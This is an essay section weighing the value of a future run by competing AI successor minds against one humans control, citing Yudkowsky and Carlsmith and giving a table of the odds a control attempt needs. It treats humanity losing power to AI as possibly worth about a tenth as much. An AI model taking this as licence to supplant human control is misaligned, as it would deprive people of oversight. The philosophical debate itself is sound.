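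### A tenth as good

One critic of Christiano valued a competitive future at about 10 percent of one that humans controlled. He put it that high because minds that keep competing and changing would come from a process somewhat like the one that produced us, so he thinks of them as an alien species. He would be sorry to see humanity lose power to unknown aliens, but would prefer them to a machine that turned everything into paperclips.

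He also thinks people could raise the figure by choosing their successors well. Software copies of human brains would be good successors because they would share our values, and machines that resembled brains in the right ways might do nearly as well. He suspects that most mammal species, if intelligent enough, would build a civilisation we would consider worthwhile. Competition would not necessarily erase the effects of such a choice. Animals still carry genes and habits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite competing fiercely ever since.

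No measurement supports the 10 percent figure. It depends on whether the aliens would be conscious and enjoy their lives, which is unknown, and on how much it matters morally that they are not like us. Someone who values all happy lives equally might put a flourishing alien civilisation close to 100 percent, while someone who cares mainly about human love and art might put it close to zero.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for the lower end because he thinks value is fragile, so that a small omission can ruin everything. For example, a mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would be content with a future like that. If small differences destroy nearly all value, then a future under most other people's control would be almost as worthless as one full of paperclips.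 A person could not even trust herself next year, after she had read a new book or fallen in love. Few people believe this, which is a reason to doubt very low estimates that rest only on the aliens being different, but not low estimates that rest on their being unconscious or miserable.

An estimate of this kind also does not settle whether to restrain competition, because that depends on what happens if the attempt goes wrong. Suppose a well-governed future is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0. The table shows how likely an attempt at control must be to succeed before it is a better bet than letting competition run:

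| Value of the competitive future | Chance needed if failure leaves an empty universe (0) | Chance needed if failure brings a permanent, cruel tyranny (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (more suffering than joy) | None, since even failure is better | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 95% |

Two people who agree that the competitive future is worth only a tenth of a good one can still reasonably disagree about whether to try to control competition. Someone who fears that a failed attempt would leave a future worth nothing will accept a low chance of success, while someone who fears that it would lead to permanent tyranny will want a better than even chance. If failure would leave the competition as it was, even a small chance of success would justify trying, as long as the attempt did little harm and used few resources.
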